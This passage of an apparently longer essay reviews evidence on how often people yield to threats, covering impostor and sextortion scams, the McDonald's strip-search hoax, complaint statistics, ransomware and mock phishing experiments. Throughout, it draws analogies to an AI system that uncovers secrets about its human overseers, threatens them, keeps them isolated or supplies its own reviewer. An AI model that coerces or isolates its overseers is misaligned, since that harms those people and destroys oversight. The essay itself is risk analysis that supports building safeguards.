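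Having a second person in the house does not always help either. Mehta reports in *'Digital Arrest' Scam* that an 80-year-old retired banker and his wife transferred 11.8 million rupees in just over three weeks to callers posing as the Mumbai police. Mukhopadhyay's friends could help because they were outside the callers' reach, but the banker's wife was probably within it, since the couple stood to lose their shared savings and their freedom.

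Some targets have real grounds for fear even though the caller is lying. *International Students and Scams* (Zhang, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 48 international students in the United States and interviewed nine. Fear of deportation could keep students talking to fake officials for longer, at a time when real officials were revoking student visas without explanation. The students trusted friends and family most for advice. But some avoided the police in case a report endangered their visa, and some did not want to report a financial loss because they had to show that they could support themselves. An overseer who expects to lose their job for admitting that a system has leverage over them has a similar reason not to report it.

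### Managers who obeyed a voice on the telephone

Between 1994 and 2004, a man claiming to be a police officer telephoned fast-food restaurants across the United States and persuaded managers to detain and strip-search their employees. He did not ask for money. The managers harmed people in their charge because a stranger told them to, which makes these cases closer to AI oversight than scams in which victims hand over their own savings.

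The best-documented call led to a lawsuit, *McDonald's Corporation v. Louise Ogborn* (Acree, 2009), which the Kentucky Court of Appeals decided. On 9 April 2004 the caller reached Donna Summers, an assistant manager at the McDonald's in Mount Washington, Kentucky. He told her that an employee had stolen a purse or wallet, and gave a description that Summers thought fitted Louise Ogborn, who was 18. On his instructions, Summers told Ogborn that the managers could search her in the office or the police could arrest her and search her at the station. Summers then searched her and took her clothes and phone. Ogborn objected throughout and asked to leave, but the managers kept her there for more than three hours. During that time Summers's fiancé, who had come in at the caller's request, sexually assaulted Ogborn under the caller's direction. The fiancé later went to prison.

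Summers was much less isolated than Tandon. She spent most of those hours outside the office, in a working restaurant full of colleagues, and could have described the call to any of them or phoned the police station. The caller's supposed authority was apparently enough to stop her from doing either. The expert witnesses at the trial all agreed that people have a strong instinct to obey perceived authority, and McDonald's had trained its staff to cooperate with the police.

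Two employees refused. Summers asked Jason Bradley, a cook, to sit with Ogborn. He spoke to the caller for several minutes, told Summers in strong language that the situation was unacceptable, and went back to work without doing anything more. The caller then had Summers bring in her fiancé instead. Much later, Summers brought in Tom Simms, a maintenance worker. The incident ended when he and several other employees concluded that the call was a fraud. Summers's supervisor came to the restaurant and called the police. By other accounts, Summers had first called a more senior manager, whom the caller claimed to have on another line, and learned that the manager had been asleep.

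Bradley and Simms may have seen the situation more clearly because they came to it late. Summers had agreed to a series of steps, each somewhat worse than the one before, and stopping would have meant admitting that the earlier ones were wrong. The two men walked in on the result and, because they were not in charge, had no decisions of their own to defend. Laboratory studies of obedience can test this explanation better than a single case can.

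Bradley refused to take part in the abuse but did not stop it, because he told only the person who was already obeying the caller. Simms also refused, but discussed the call with colleagues, and together they could overrule the caller. An overseer who rejects a suspicious request without telling anyone may do as little good as Bradley did if the AI system can ask someone else.

The fiancé was also a third person, but he made things worse. The caller had chosen him, through Summers, and told him what was supposedly going on, much as the AI agent in AISI's test supplied its own reviewer. In other calls, a colleague who came in uninvited ended the caller's control over the victim. One colleague confronted the caller, who hung up. Another had only come to fetch some keys.

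Officials disagreed about how much blame the managers deserved. In the Associated Press's *Hoax involving strip-search calls crosses country* (2004), a Massachusetts police sergeant considered the managers in his cases victims too, while an Arizona sheriff called managers who fell for the hoax "ignorant" and thought they should face charges if the evidence supported them. Legal outcomes also varied. A South Dakota jury acquitted one assistant manager, and a manager in Texas paid a $500 fine. Summers lost her job and accepted a misdemeanour conviction without admitting guilt, but the jury in the Kentucky lawsuit did not find her negligent and awarded her damages against McDonald's.

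That jury held McDonald's responsible because its legal department had known about the calls for years and had chosen not to warn restaurant staff. In a statement that ABC News published as *McDonald's Response* (2005), the company said that it had given managers guidance on such hoaxes before 2004. It also quoted its operations manual, which forbade staff to search anyone and required them to take the caller's name and number and immediately call the local police. Calling the police would probably have exposed the hoax within minutes. The jury heard four weeks of evidence, so its finding deserves more weight than a press statement. Even if those rules were already in the manual that April, they made no difference to what Summers did, and written rules give little protection if the person on duty has never practised them.

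### Shame and repeated demands

Embarrassment helped the caller to continue for so long. According to the Associated Press, restaurant officials were often reluctant to publicise the calls, which was one reason police forces took years to connect them. In sextortion, shame is what the offender threatens, as well as a reason for victims to keep quiet afterwards. *Sextortion* (2024), a review of the research, defines the crime as threatening to share nude or sexual images of someone to make them meet a demand, such as paying money. *To pay or not to pay* (Cross, Holt and Holt, 2025) points out that some offenders have such images and others only claim to.

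Tandon could protest because she knew that she had not laundered any money, but many sextortion victims cannot say that the material is false. *Pay, or your wife will see this!* (2025) draws on in-depth interviews with 26 Nigerian men who were blackmailed, after a quarrel or a disappointment, by women with whom they had been in consensual relationships. The men reported shame, isolation and suicidal thoughts. Roberta O'Malley of the University of South Florida (USF) studied online communities of victims and surveyed 169 men about financial sextortion. Many felt shame and embarrassment and blamed themselves, according to USF's *Romantic scheme for financial gain*. O'Malley also observes that a threat seems more real, and compliance more likely, if the offender can identify the victim's school or employer. An AI system that works inside a company would already have the name of an overseer's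 employer, and probably that of their manager.

Victims isolate themselves, and offenders exploit this. *Breaking the silence*, a study of how victims cope, stresses their uncertainty about when and where the offender might publish their files, an uncertainty that offenders use to control and isolate them. Payment cannot remove it, because victims cannot check that the offender has deleted anything.

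Paying also often fails to end the demands. Knysna-Plett Herald's *Sextortion scams surge worldwide as teenage boys remain primary targets* (2026) describes an analysis of victims' reports in which 55% of those who had paid said that the blackmail continued, with demands for more money. This figure comes from a newspaper summary, and it could be too high because people whose first payment ended the blackmail may have been less likely to report it. Still, it fits Schelling's view that a concession invites further demands.

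There is fairly good evidence that shame stops victims of sextortion from seeking help, but it does not extend to every scam. *Image-Based Sexual Abuse Associated Factors* (2023), a systematic review, cites two studies in which many victims of sextortion or of the unauthorised sharing of intimate images did not seek help. It also cites research in which victims of unauthorised sharing did go to the police. Victims have some reason to fear the consequences, since the review links both kinds of abuse to losing a job. By contrast, Huang and colleagues found in a survey that 297 of 409 defrauded students had not gone to the police, and only seven gave embarrassment as the main reason. More than half said they had lost too little. Most of these students had fallen for impersonators, offers of a rebate on online orders or fraudulent trades in game items, and such frauds need not involve a secret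 the victim wants to hide. An overseer's reluctance to report a threat will probably also depend on what the AI system has found out about them.

A sextortion threat is much weaker once the victim has told the people the blackmailer threatened to tell. A few words with his wife were enough to free Mukhopadhyay, but some of the Nigerian men were trying to keep their wives from finding out. A colleague or confidential adviser may be easier to tell, and even one person who knows can point out that paying may not end the demands.

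### The people who hung up

Newspapers and courts rarely deal with threats that failed, because someone who hangs up after a minute loses nothing and has little to tell a reporter. A loss as large as one doctor's $300,000 makes international news. The cases in this section are therefore among the worst, and they are very weak evidence of how often people yield.

The success rate of the restaurant calls, for example, is unknown. Acree counts more than thirty successes at McDonald's alone, but nobody knows how many managers refused, and many who did may soon have forgotten the call. According to Overlawyered's *strip search hoax*, a post on a legal blog, the caller would try dozens of restaurants until he found someone who believed him. Thirty successes would be a rate of 50% in 60 calls but 1% in 3,000.

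Cases in which people obeyed are more likely to become public, because scam victims who give in lose money and the restaurant managers who obeyed left an employee with grounds to sue. Reports about AI systems have the opposite bias, since refusals are more likely to become public. Combining the two sets of cases in the hope that the biases cancel out would be a mistake.

Hindsight can also distort victims' accounts. Tandon and Mukhopadhyay told their stories after learning that the callers were frauds, and people who know the outcome may remember doubts they never had or forget doubts they did have. Huang and colleagues caution that their three stages come from such retrospective accounts and do not record what victims thought and felt at the time. The evidence in the Mount Washington case is unusually solid because a camera in the office recorded the events. But the recording cannot show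 what Summers believed, and by the time of the trial she was suing her employer, which gave her a reason to stress how thoroughly the caller had deceived her.

The same gaps affect the evidence on what makes people stop obeying a caller. In these cases, outside intervention and independent checks worked when they happened, but the published cases leave out people who asked a friend in the first five minutes and then hung up. Talking to someone may therefore protect people far more often than these cases suggest. Researchers can find out only by asking everyone who received a threat, including those who ignored it.

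## Surveys and records of how often threatened people give in

Scam complaint websites give a fuller count of people who received threats than newspapers or courts do, because many people report scams even when they lost no money. These reports suggest that most people who receive a fraudulent threat do not pay, though the share depends heavily on the kind of threat and on who reports it.

### Threats in the complaint records

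Scam Tracker is a website where people and businesses in the United States and Canada report scams to the Better Business Bureau (BBB), a network of organisations that promotes trust between businesses and consumers. It published more than 146,000 reports in 2025. The BBB Institute for Marketplace Trust's *2025 BBB Scam Tracker Risk Report* (2026) sorts most of them into "carrot" scams, which promise a reward, and "stick" scams, which rely on a threat or an emergency. Stick scams made up 10.7% of the reports, or about 15,600, and 9.8% of these included a financial loss. Carrot scams made up 60.3%, and 57.4% of these included a loss. The institute's *2022 BBB Scam Tracker Risk Report* (2024) also shows a wide gap, with losses in 17.6% of 4,245 stick reports and 51.1% of 27,613 carrot reports.

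This does not mean that promises work six times as well as threats. Online purchase scams are the largest group of carrot scams, and 89.3% of consumers who reported one had lost money. People usually discover that a shop is fake after they have paid, so almost nobody reports a fake shop that failed to cheat them. Threats are much easier to notice, so someone who hangs up on a false tax inspector knows they have a scam to report.

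The 9.8% average also combines threats with very different loss rates. Among consumers, 1.7% of reports about fake tax collectors included a loss, compared with 4.8% for fake debt collectors, 16.8% for callers who threatened to cut off a utility, 25.3% for other government impostors, 27.8% for fake technical support and 28% for invented family emergencies. Debt collection accounts for about half of consumer reports in the stick category, so the average mostly reflects how people respond to fake debt collectors. A change in the mix of scams, rather than people becoming harder to frighten, could explain much of the fall from 17.6% to 9.8%.

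Even the individual categories mix coercion with other deception. The median loss to government impostors was only $149, which suggests that many of these victims paid a small bogus fee and did not believe they were about to go to jail. The figures also leave out people who gave in without losing money, such as those who handed a fake tax collector a Social Security number instead of a payment.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, collects far more reports, including over a million about impostors in 2025, with losses of $3.5 billion (FTC, 2026). About four in five of these reports mentioned no financial loss, according to Quartz (2026), and the median loss among the rest was $700. So roughly 20% reported losing money, about twice the BBB's figure for stick scams. But impostors do not always threaten their targets. Some pretend to help, for example by posing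 as a bank and warning that a thief is emptying the target's account, so that the frightened target moves the money to "protect" it.

Reports of government impostors rose by 40% in 2025, partly because of text messages about unpaid road tolls that threatened late fees or the suspension of a vehicle's registration. Scammers can send such messages to huge numbers of people at almost no cost. If most recipients delete them and some report them, the share of reports that involve a loss falls, even though someone called by a fake police officer is in as much danger as before.

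### What people did once they answered

A survey of people who had used Scam Tracker gives a better picture of what happens between the first contact and a payment. DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues (2019), in *Exposed to Scams*, report the answers of 1,408 Americans and Canadians who had reported a scam of any kind. Nearly half (47%) had refused to engage, for example by hanging up or deleting the email. Another 30% engaged but lost nothing, and 23% engaged and lost money. Three of the scams relied on fear, and the results for these can be set beside the BBB's more recent complaint figures:

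| Scam | People surveyed | Engaged | Lost money | Lost money, 2025 complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical support | 225 | 64% | 32% | 27.8% |
| Debt collection | 112 | 38% | 12% | 4.8% |
| Tax collection | 200 | 15% | 3% | 1.7% |

The complaint figures come from roughly 1,000 reports about technical support, more than 6,000 about debt collection and 2,000 about tax collection. The survey figures are higher in every row, perhaps because people who had lost a lot were more eager to take part. The median loss in the survey was $600, compared with $152 in the BBB's report on complaints from 2018.

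Among people in the table who engaged with the scammer, about half lost money in technical support scams, a third in debt collection scams and a fifth in tax scams, although that last fraction represents only about six people out of 30. These rates may be more relevant to overseers than the lower ones. Members of the public can ignore unknown callers, but an overseer's job requires reading what the AI system writes. However, the people who engaged probably already found the scammer's story believable, so overseers who have no choice about engaging should give in less often than those people did.

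DeLiema, Li and Mottola (2023), in *Correlates of responding to and becoming victimized by fraud*, compared four types of scam using 1,375 responses from the same survey. People were less likely to respond to threat scams, and less likely to lose money to them, than to scams that offered a reward. The odds of losing money were highest for purchase scams. This pattern matches the complaint records, as expected, since everyone in the survey had filed a complaint.

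Lonely people were more likely to respond to threat scams and to lose money to them, according to a summary of the analysis in *Does One Size Fit All?* (DeLiema, Li and colleagues, 2022). Losses were also more common among people who thought the scammer seemed official, had nobody to discuss the matter with, or rated themselves as good at handling money. People who had already heard of the scam were less likely to respond or to pay. Across all types of scam in the 2019 report, 9% of people who had heard of the scam beforehand lost money, compared with 34% of those who had not.

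People who could not have raised $2,000 within a month were less likely to respond to a threat scam. This may be a version of Schelling's point about people who cannot deliver what a threat demands, since a demand for money has less force against someone who has none. The summary is inconsistent about whether financial literacy protects people from losing money to threat scams. The result on self-rated competence is more interesting for oversight because it matches Scamwatch's warning about people who trust their own judgement.

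Time pressure and intimidation often accompany threats. Among survey respondents who had engaged with a scammer, those who lost money reported more of both than those who did not. But hindsight may have affected these answers, as it can in the case reports. The comparison also combines threats with offers, so some of the reported time pressure may have come from hurrying to catch a bargain.

A fifth of the people who engaged said that an organisation such as a bank had tried to stop the scam. Of these people, 51% avoided losing money, which DeLiema and colleagues call promising, but so did about 57% of everyone who engaged. The interventions may still have helped, because bank staff tend to step in when a customer is already about to pay. The survey cannot show how many of these customers would have paid without the warning.

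Most people who resist a scam seem to do so without help, although the cases of Tandon and Mukhopadhyay suggested that outside help is what frees people. When the BBB Institute for Marketplace Trust asked people in 2022 what had helped them avoid a loss, 73.9% said they had felt that something was wrong, and only about 10% mentioned advice from a friend or relative. Respondents could choose several answers, and few had faced anything like a week of "digital custody". Friends may matter most in the minority of cases where that feeling doesn't protect people.

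### The people who never complain

The FTC (2025), in a report on older consumers, cites research in which only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud had complained to a Better Business Bureau or a government body. Adjusting for this underreporting, the agency estimates that older Americans lost between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion to fraud in 2024, compared with about $2.4 billion in reported losses.

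As with overseers who yield in silence, the distortion comes from any difference in reporting between people who paid and people who refused. Let k be the number of times more likely a person who lost money is to report the scam than a person who did not. Then

true odds of losing money = odds in the reports ÷ k

The BBB's figure of 9.8% is correct if people who lost money to a threat scam are as likely to report it as people who didn't. If they are ten times as likely to report, because they want their money back, the true rate is only about 1%. If shame makes them half as likely, it is about 18%. Nobody has measured this difference in reporting for threat scams, so the complaint records can't show whether giving in is very rare or fairly common.

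It is unclear whether k is above or below 1. Shame may stop some victims from reporting. In the BBB Institute for Marketplace Trust's survey of 2,820 people who had reported scams in 2025, 39.5% had felt shame or embarrassment and reported anyway. But a person who deletes a threatening message also has little reason to spend ten minutes on a form. I expect this lack of motivation to be the larger effect for mass messages, and shame to matter more when the threat involves a secret, as in sextortion.

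Reporting habits also differ between groups. In 2024 people aged 60 and over filed 421,031 fraud reports with the FTC and its partners, of which 109,580 (26%) mentioned a loss. Younger adults reported losses at a higher rate. Older people may be harder to fool, or they may be more conscientious about reporting scams that failed, since they file many more reports without a loss.

Large swings from year to year are another reason to treat these rates with caution. Among people who reported a fraud to the FTC, the share who had lost money rose from 27% in 2023 to 38% in 2024, while the number of reports stayed about the same. People in general did not become that much easier to defraud in a year, so either the scams or the people reporting them changed.

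A general population survey avoids this problem because it includes people who never complained. *Exposed to Scams* (DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues, 2025), a later study with the same title, surveyed 3,087 American adults online in October 2023 and found that 19% had lost money to a scam in the previous year. Quotas made the sample resemble the population in gender, ethnicity, education and income, but it was not drawn at random. More importantly, the 19% is a share of all adults surveyed, not of those who received a threat, and it includes investment and romance scams.

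### Personality is a weak guide

Research on scam victims offers little support for the idea that organisations could choose overseers who reliably resist threats. *The Cyberpsychology of Deception*, a systematic review of 18 empirical studies, finds that impulsivity, trust and a tendency to defer to authority recur as influences on whether people comply with scams. But the studies differ so much in their methods, reporting and the scams they cover that the review recommends studying each type of scam separately. Much of the earlier research also tested how students or employees respond to simulated phishing emails, often after warning them that a test was coming. People who expect a fake email and have nothing to lose are a poor guide to how someone would respond to a threat they believed, such as arrest.

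In a 2025 survey by DeLiema and colleagues, answers to an established questionnaire on how people behave towards authority did not predict who had lost money, although the restaurant managers' behaviour makes deference to authority seem the most plausible trait to look for. Beliefs about wealth did predict it. Among people who most strongly saw wealth as a contest in which one person's gain is another's loss, 25% had been victims, compared with 14% of those who held this view least. Victims were also more common among people who saw the world as unfair, though being robbed may have led them to that belief.

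The result on authority is not decisive, because the survey combined threats with investment offers and romance scams, where obedience matters less. It also measured a general attitude, and Summers might have given ordinary answers on such a questionnaire and still obeyed a caller who claimed to be the police, because the caller had made refusing look like obstructing an investigation.

Loneliness has somewhat better support as a predictor, at least in threat scams, and so does a tendency to panic. In the BBB's 2022 survey, people who said they were less likely to panic under stress were also less likely to have lost money. But respondents described themselves after the event, and someone who has just panicked and paid may well conclude that they panic easily. This research would not let an employer predict with any confidence which overseer would give in.

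### Organisations, officials and spies

Employees who approve payments resemble overseers more closely than most scam victims do, because they too guard something that belongs to others. Businesses lost money in 18.5% of the scams they reported to the Better Business Bureau in 2025, compared with 39.8% for consumers. Part of this difference arises because the two groups report different kinds of scam. Businesses also lost money less often on fake online purchases (64.1% compared with 89.3%), the only type that allows a direct comparison, though this scam involves no threat.

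Two other business scams look more like an attack on an overseer. In business email compromise, someone impersonates a senior executive and tells an employee to send money to a new account. Of the reported attempts, 12.2% led to a loss, with a median of $5,175. Fake invoices, which often come with an urgent warning that an important service is about to lapse, led to a loss in 6% of reports. In both scams, employees had to decide whether to approve a payment under pressure from an apparent authority, and about nine in ten reported attempts failed. But firms that never notice they have paid a fake invoice will not report it, and those that do notice may choose not to. *UK Cybercrime, Victims and Reporting* (Sikra, Renaud and Thomas, 2023), a systematic review, describes underreporting by organisations as well as individuals, which makes it hard for the police to judge the scale of the problem.

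Ransomware is a much harsher test because the threat is usually real. Criminals lock an organisation's files, often after stealing copies, and demand payment to unlock the files and keep the copies private. Coveware, a company that victims hire to negotiate with these criminals, has reported that 85% of its cases ended in payment in early 2019, but only 23% did in the third quarter of 2025. These figures cover only victims who sought Coveware's help. They may be too high, because organisations with good backups may never need a negotiator, or too low, because organisations that pay quietly on the first day are also left out.

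The fall is large, and a change in clients is unlikely to explain all of it. Backups reduce L, the threatened loss, because an organisation that can restore its files loses less by refusing. Victims may also have learned that criminals who promise to delete stolen data often keep it, which raises p_c, the chance of suffering the penalty despite paying. If either explanation is right, changes in circumstances or beliefs made organisations firmer, without their managers having to become braver.

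Threatened election officials also resemble overseers in being individuals with public duties. In a 2024 survey of more than 900 local election officials by the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute in New York, 38% said that they had experienced threats, harassment or abuse. The survey measured how often officials face pressure, not how often they change a decision because of it. Many of these threats include no precise demand, and an official who certifies a result on time has not obviously given in. The survey also covered only people still in the job, so it missed anyone who had resigned out of fear, even though resignation may be what the threatener wanted. An overseer who asks for a transfer after a frightening exchange with an AI system would be just as hard to count.

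Espionage records don't show how often threatened people give in. Researchers at the US Department of Defense have catalogued Americans caught spying since 1947, and coercion appears in far fewer of these cases than money or divided loyalties. But this is the share of known spies who were coerced, not the share of coerced people who became spies. If 5 out of 100 known spies had acted under a threat, the yield rate would be 50% if foreign agents had threatened ten people, but 1% if they had threatened 500. The catalogue also leaves out employees who refused and reported the approach, and those who yielded but were never caught. The low figure may only reflect that intelligence services prefer to pay, since a willing source is less likely than a frightened one to confess to a security officer.

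This evidence does not show that professionals are harder to frighten than the public, because the difference between businesses and consumers is small compared with the differences among organisations facing different threats. Organisations lost money in 6% of reported fake invoice cases, while victims paid in 85% of Coveware's ransomware cases in early 2019. These figures count different things, but the contrast makes sense, because a clerk who refuses a fake invoice loses nothing, while a hospital that refuses a ransomware gang may lose its records. An overseer whose AI system has found a damaging secret is in a position closer to the hospital's.

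## Field experiments with mock fraud and false orders

Researchers who run a mock scam know who received it, including people who hung up and forgot about it. They also see what each person did, so they don't depend on victims to recognise a fraud, remember it correctly and admit to it. Such experiments are rare because they deceive people who have not agreed to take part, and researchers keep the threats mild for the same reason.

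### A government agency that did not exist

In late 2021, Yu, Mottola and colleagues imitated a common fraud by targeting 644 older people in the Chicago area with letters and phone calls from an invented agency, the "US Retirement Protection Task Force" (*Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*, 2023). The targets belonged to a long-running study of ageing and were 85.6 years old on average. A live agent told them about unusual activity on a file that affected their Social Security and Medicare benefits (the US public pension and health insurance for older people) and asked whether they had authorised it.

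The agent spoke to 203 of the 644. Of these, 186 answered one of two calls and 17 rang the number they had received. In this group, 97 people were sceptical and gave nothing away, while 106 talked without scepticism or gave information. Those 106 people make up 16.4% of everyone the researchers targeted, but 52% of those the agent reached. The two figures fit together as follows:

rate per target = share of targets reached × rate per person reached

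16.4% = 31.5% × 52.2%

The rate per target helps predict how much damage a wave of scam calls will do to a population. The rate per person reached is a better guide to how people act once they are paying attention to a message, and so to how overseers might respond. People who answer calls from strangers may be unusually trusting, which would make the 52% figure too high for everyone else. Of the 17 who rang the agency themselves, 12 (71%) were among the 106. But the people the agent never reached had trust scores similar to the others', so this bias is probably modest.

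A bigger problem is that the 52% overstates how many people complied, because the 106 included people who merely chatted without suspicion or confirmed that they had not changed their account. About 12% of all targets (roughly 38% of those reached) gave personal information, and nearly 5% (roughly 15% of those reached) gave the last four digits of their Social Security number. The agent also did not threaten anyone. It implied that a stranger might be tampering with people's benefits, but attached no penalty to hanging up. Yu and colleagues expect that the much greater pressure real fraudsters apply would have deceived many more people. It probably would have, although pressure also makes some people suspicious.

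Loneliness did not differ visibly between the groups (P = .90). Individual scores ranged from 1 to 4.8, with an average of 2.2 among the sceptics and 2.3 among both the 106 and those the agent never reached. Social network size did not differ clearly either. DeLiema and colleagues, by contrast, found that lonely people were more likely to lose money to threat scams, but they asked about loneliness after the scam, and being cheated may make people feel lonelier.

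We can't learn much from either result about imposed isolation. Everyone in the Chicago experiment, lonely or sociable, could hang up and call a relative. Ruchika Tandon, the neurologist in "digital custody", had plenty of people around her, and the scammers isolated her anyway. An employer can't protect overseers just by choosing sociable ones if an AI system can persuade them to keep a threat secret.

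The 106 had the lowest scores for scam awareness, even when the researchers excluded people with dementia. The sceptics scored highest on questions about finance, but that difference was no longer statistically significant without the participants who had dementia.

### A call from the payroll office

A telephone experiment at Arizona State University involved people of working age and used an explicit threat of a penalty. In *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams*, Tu, Doupé and colleagues (2019) report that an automatic dialler called the work phones of 3,000 staff during one week in March 2017. They randomly divided the numbers into ten groups of 300 and gave each group a different version of the call, although several versions used the same script. In every version, a recording asked the listener to press 1 to continue and then enter the last four digits of their Social Security number.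 For ethical reasons, the system recorded whether people entered digits but not which ones.

Some people entered digits and then said in a short survey that the call had not convinced them. Tu and colleagues left them out and counted the rest as "possibly tricked". By this measure the calls tricked 3.7% of the 3,000 targets, but the rate varied enormously between versions:

| Supposed caller | Message | Possibly tricked, out of 300 |
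|---|---|---|
| Tax agency | Lawsuit over unpaid tax | 2 (0.7%) |
| Tax agency | Unclaimed tax return | 1 (0.3%) |
| University payroll office | Pay withheld | 21 (7.0%) |
| University payroll office | Bonus issued | 18 (6.0%) |
| University payroll office, with its name on the display | Pay withheld | 31 (10.3%) |

The other five groups heard the lawsuit message with a different voice, accent or area code, and none of these versions tricked more than 12 people.

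Threats worked no better than promised rewards. Calls about a lawsuit or withheld pay tricked 23 of 600 people, compared with 19 of 600 for calls about a tax return or a bonus, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = .53). This doesn't contradict the complaint records, in which rewards lead to losses far more often than threats do. In those records, the rewards came from fake shops and the threats from fake debt collectors, whereas in this experiment the good and bad news came from the same supposed caller.

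Tu and colleagues' results do not support the claim in their abstract that a faked caller ID was the key factor. Calls that displayed the office's name tricked 31 people, compared with 21 for calls that did not, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .147, even before correcting for the number of comparisons). The organization the caller claimed to represent clearly mattered. Calls claiming to be from the payroll office tricked 39 people out of 600, while calls claiming to be from the tax agency tricked three. This exaggerates the contrast a little, because the payroll calls came from a local number and those tax calls from a Washington one. In another tax group, which received the lawsuit message from a local number, six people fell for it. Even in this fairer comparison, the difference between 21 and six victims is unlikely to be due to chance (p is below .01 on a standard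 test).

Most of the difference between the two supposed callers arose before the recording asked for anything sensitive. After the messages about pay and the bonus, 98 people out of 600 pressed 1 to continue, compared with 21 after the two tax messages. Of those who continued, 53% of the payroll group and 38% of the tax group entered digits. In the survey, people who had seen through the tax calls mostly said that the tax agency would never call like this, or that they already knew about such scams. People whom the payroll calls had convinced mentioned wanting to be paid and trusting their work phone. A few believed the number belonged to the university, although none of the numbers did. Only 44 people left recorded comments, so these reasons are only suggestive.

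Tu and colleagues also mention an older experiment in which 50 employees received calls from colleagues they knew, and 32% gave away their online banking passwords. An organisation's own AI system does not have to pretend to be an insider. Its messages arrive through the usual channels and concern the overseer's own work, so an overseer is unlikely to dismiss them as quickly as the university staff dismissed the tax agency.

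The experiment could not measure what share of the people who heard the message entered digits, because most calls went to voicemail and the system could not count people who listened for a few seconds and hung up. That share must lie between 4.9%, the rate among all 3,000 targets, and 58%, the rate among the 256 who pressed 1. The second figure is high because those people had already taken the call seriously.

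The calls did nothing to isolate the people who received them. Less than three hours after the calls began, somebody at the journalism school recognised them as a scam, and within another two hours the school had warned all its staff by email. Thousands of calls in one week give many people a chance to recognise the scam and warn others, whereas an AI system that threatens a single overseer leaves only that person to do so, and shame or fear may stop them.

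### Authority and urgency in workplace email

Phishing emails are meant to trick people into opening a malicious link or giving away a password. Many employers test their staff with harmless imitations, and the records of these tests are by far the largest source of data on how employees respond to deceptive requests. Researchers label each email with cues such as authority (it seems to come from someone entitled to give instructions) or urgency (it demands quick action), and compare how many people click on each.

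Studies disagree on whether authority cues make phishing emails more effective. Williams, Hinds and Joinson (2018), in *Exploring Susceptibility to Phishing in the Workplace*, analysed nine mock phishing emails sent to about 62,000 employees and found that people were more likely to click when an email contained authority cues. Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, sent more than 13,000 emails to over 1,300 employees of 20 European companies during 2024, and 5.1% led to an unsafe action such as clicking a link or submitting data. Neither authority nor urgency had a measurable relationship with unsafe actions (p > .7), and fear had a very weak one. Emails that appealed to helpfulness or seemed to come from inside the company were somewhat more effective, as the payroll calls were in Arizona, but these effects were also small.

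One reason the results conflict is that these studies test far fewer messages than people. Nine emails are a small sample, even if 62,000 employees receive them, and a single implausible story can make a cue look ineffective. *An Analysis of the Impact of Psychological Factors and Techniques Across Different Types of Social Engineering* (2026) reports that authority was the least effective cue in phishing emails, but attributes this to the scenario rather than to authority itself. The studies also label cues loosely. Tóth and colleagues marked most of their 31 templates as authoritative, including a DHL parcel notice and an invitation to a Zoom webinar, neither of which resembles an order from a superior.

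Urgency also affects people in opposite ways. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), a study of phishing emails written by language models, participants explained why messages seemed credible or suspicious. When they cited urgency or pressure as a reason, 52.4% of the mentions counted in the message's favor and 47.6% against it. One participant took a warning of delays after 48 hours seriously, while another wondered why the matter had to be urgent at all. An average effect of zero, like the one Tóth and colleagues found, could therefore arise because some people hurry and others become wary. That result is also weak evidence about the effect of stricter time pressure. Someone reading an email marked urgent can still stop and ask a colleague, which Tandon could not do when a "police officer" gave her five minutes.

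A threat's success seems to depend mainly on whether it is believable and concerns something the reader cares about. In the European companies, a notice of a policy breach and a complaint about copyright on Instagram each caught 2.7% of recipients, and a warning that personal data had turned up on the dark web caught nobody. A routine request from the personnel department to update one's details caught 10.8%. But *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) summarises an earlier study in which 37.3% of recipients clicked on an email threatening their course registration, compared with an average of 13.3% across the study's emails.

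Hydari and colleagues' own data come from 17 mock phishing campaigns at a large research university between 2016 and 2020. The 19,341 employees received 192,840 emails and clicked on 12.5%. In the campaigns where the software tracked opening, employees opened only 35% of the emails. Dividing 12.5% by 35% suggests that about a third of those who opened an email clicked, but this estimate is rough because the other campaigns didn't track opening. Like the Chicago experiment, these data suggest that the rate among people reached was about three times the rate among all targets.

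Employees who had clicked on one email clicked on the next one 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who had not. Hydari and colleagues attribute much of this gap to lasting differences between employees, and estimate that clicking once itself raises the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. This effect was stronger after urgent emails and weaker after authoritative ones. Past behaviour may predict who will click better than a personality questionnaire does, but it still predicts poorly, since four out of five people who clicked did not click the next time. The lasting differences may also come more from people's jobs than from their characters.

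Rates per email also understate how many people slip up over a longer period. In the European companies, 5.1% of emails succeeded, but 35.5% of employees did something unsafe at least once during the year, even though they had been told to expect tests and nobody received more than ten emails. An overseer who resists nine threats out of ten is likewise a weak safeguard against an AI system that keeps trying.

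### Mild threats and small stakes

All these experiments recorded what people did on an ordinary day, which is a major advantage over surveys. But the pressure was slight. The messages were short, nobody kept the targets on the line or forbade them to talk to others, and most of the penalties were minor, such as a late payment or an administrative nuisance. Even so, complaints about the Arizona calls led the university's ethics board to halt them for about 12 hours. The personnel department had already refused to let the researchers use its name.

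The rates would be a minimum only for overseers who feel they have little to lose by approving. Overseers under serious threat would not necessarily yield more often, because the experiments involved both mild threats and little perceived harm from complying. A target expects to lose little by clicking a link or entering four digits, whereas an overseer may know that an approval could hurt many people. In the inequality for yielding, C and L were both small, and the yield rate depends on the balance between them.

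### An overdose by telephone

The stakes of complying were much higher in a hospital experiment that Charles Hofling and colleagues published in 1966. It tested the kind of obedience Stanley Milgram had studied in the laboratory, but in a real workplace. According to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, a man calling himself Dr Smith telephoned 22 nurses on night duty, none of whom had met him, and told each to give a patient 20 mg of a drug called Astroten. The label gave 10 mg as the maximum daily dose, the drug was not on the ward's approved list, and hospital rules forbade nurses to give medication on telephone orders. Dr Smith said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the form when he arrived in about ten minutes.

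Of the 22 nurses, 21 set out to give the overdose before a hidden observer stopped them. The drug was a harmless placebo. Only one nurse asked who Dr Smith was and why he was on the ward. The researchers also described the situation to 33 nurses and student nurses at another hospital, and 31 said they would refuse. The two groups are not directly comparable, because most of these 33 were students and none was taking orders from a doctor by telephone. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on overseers' predictions that they would resist pressure.

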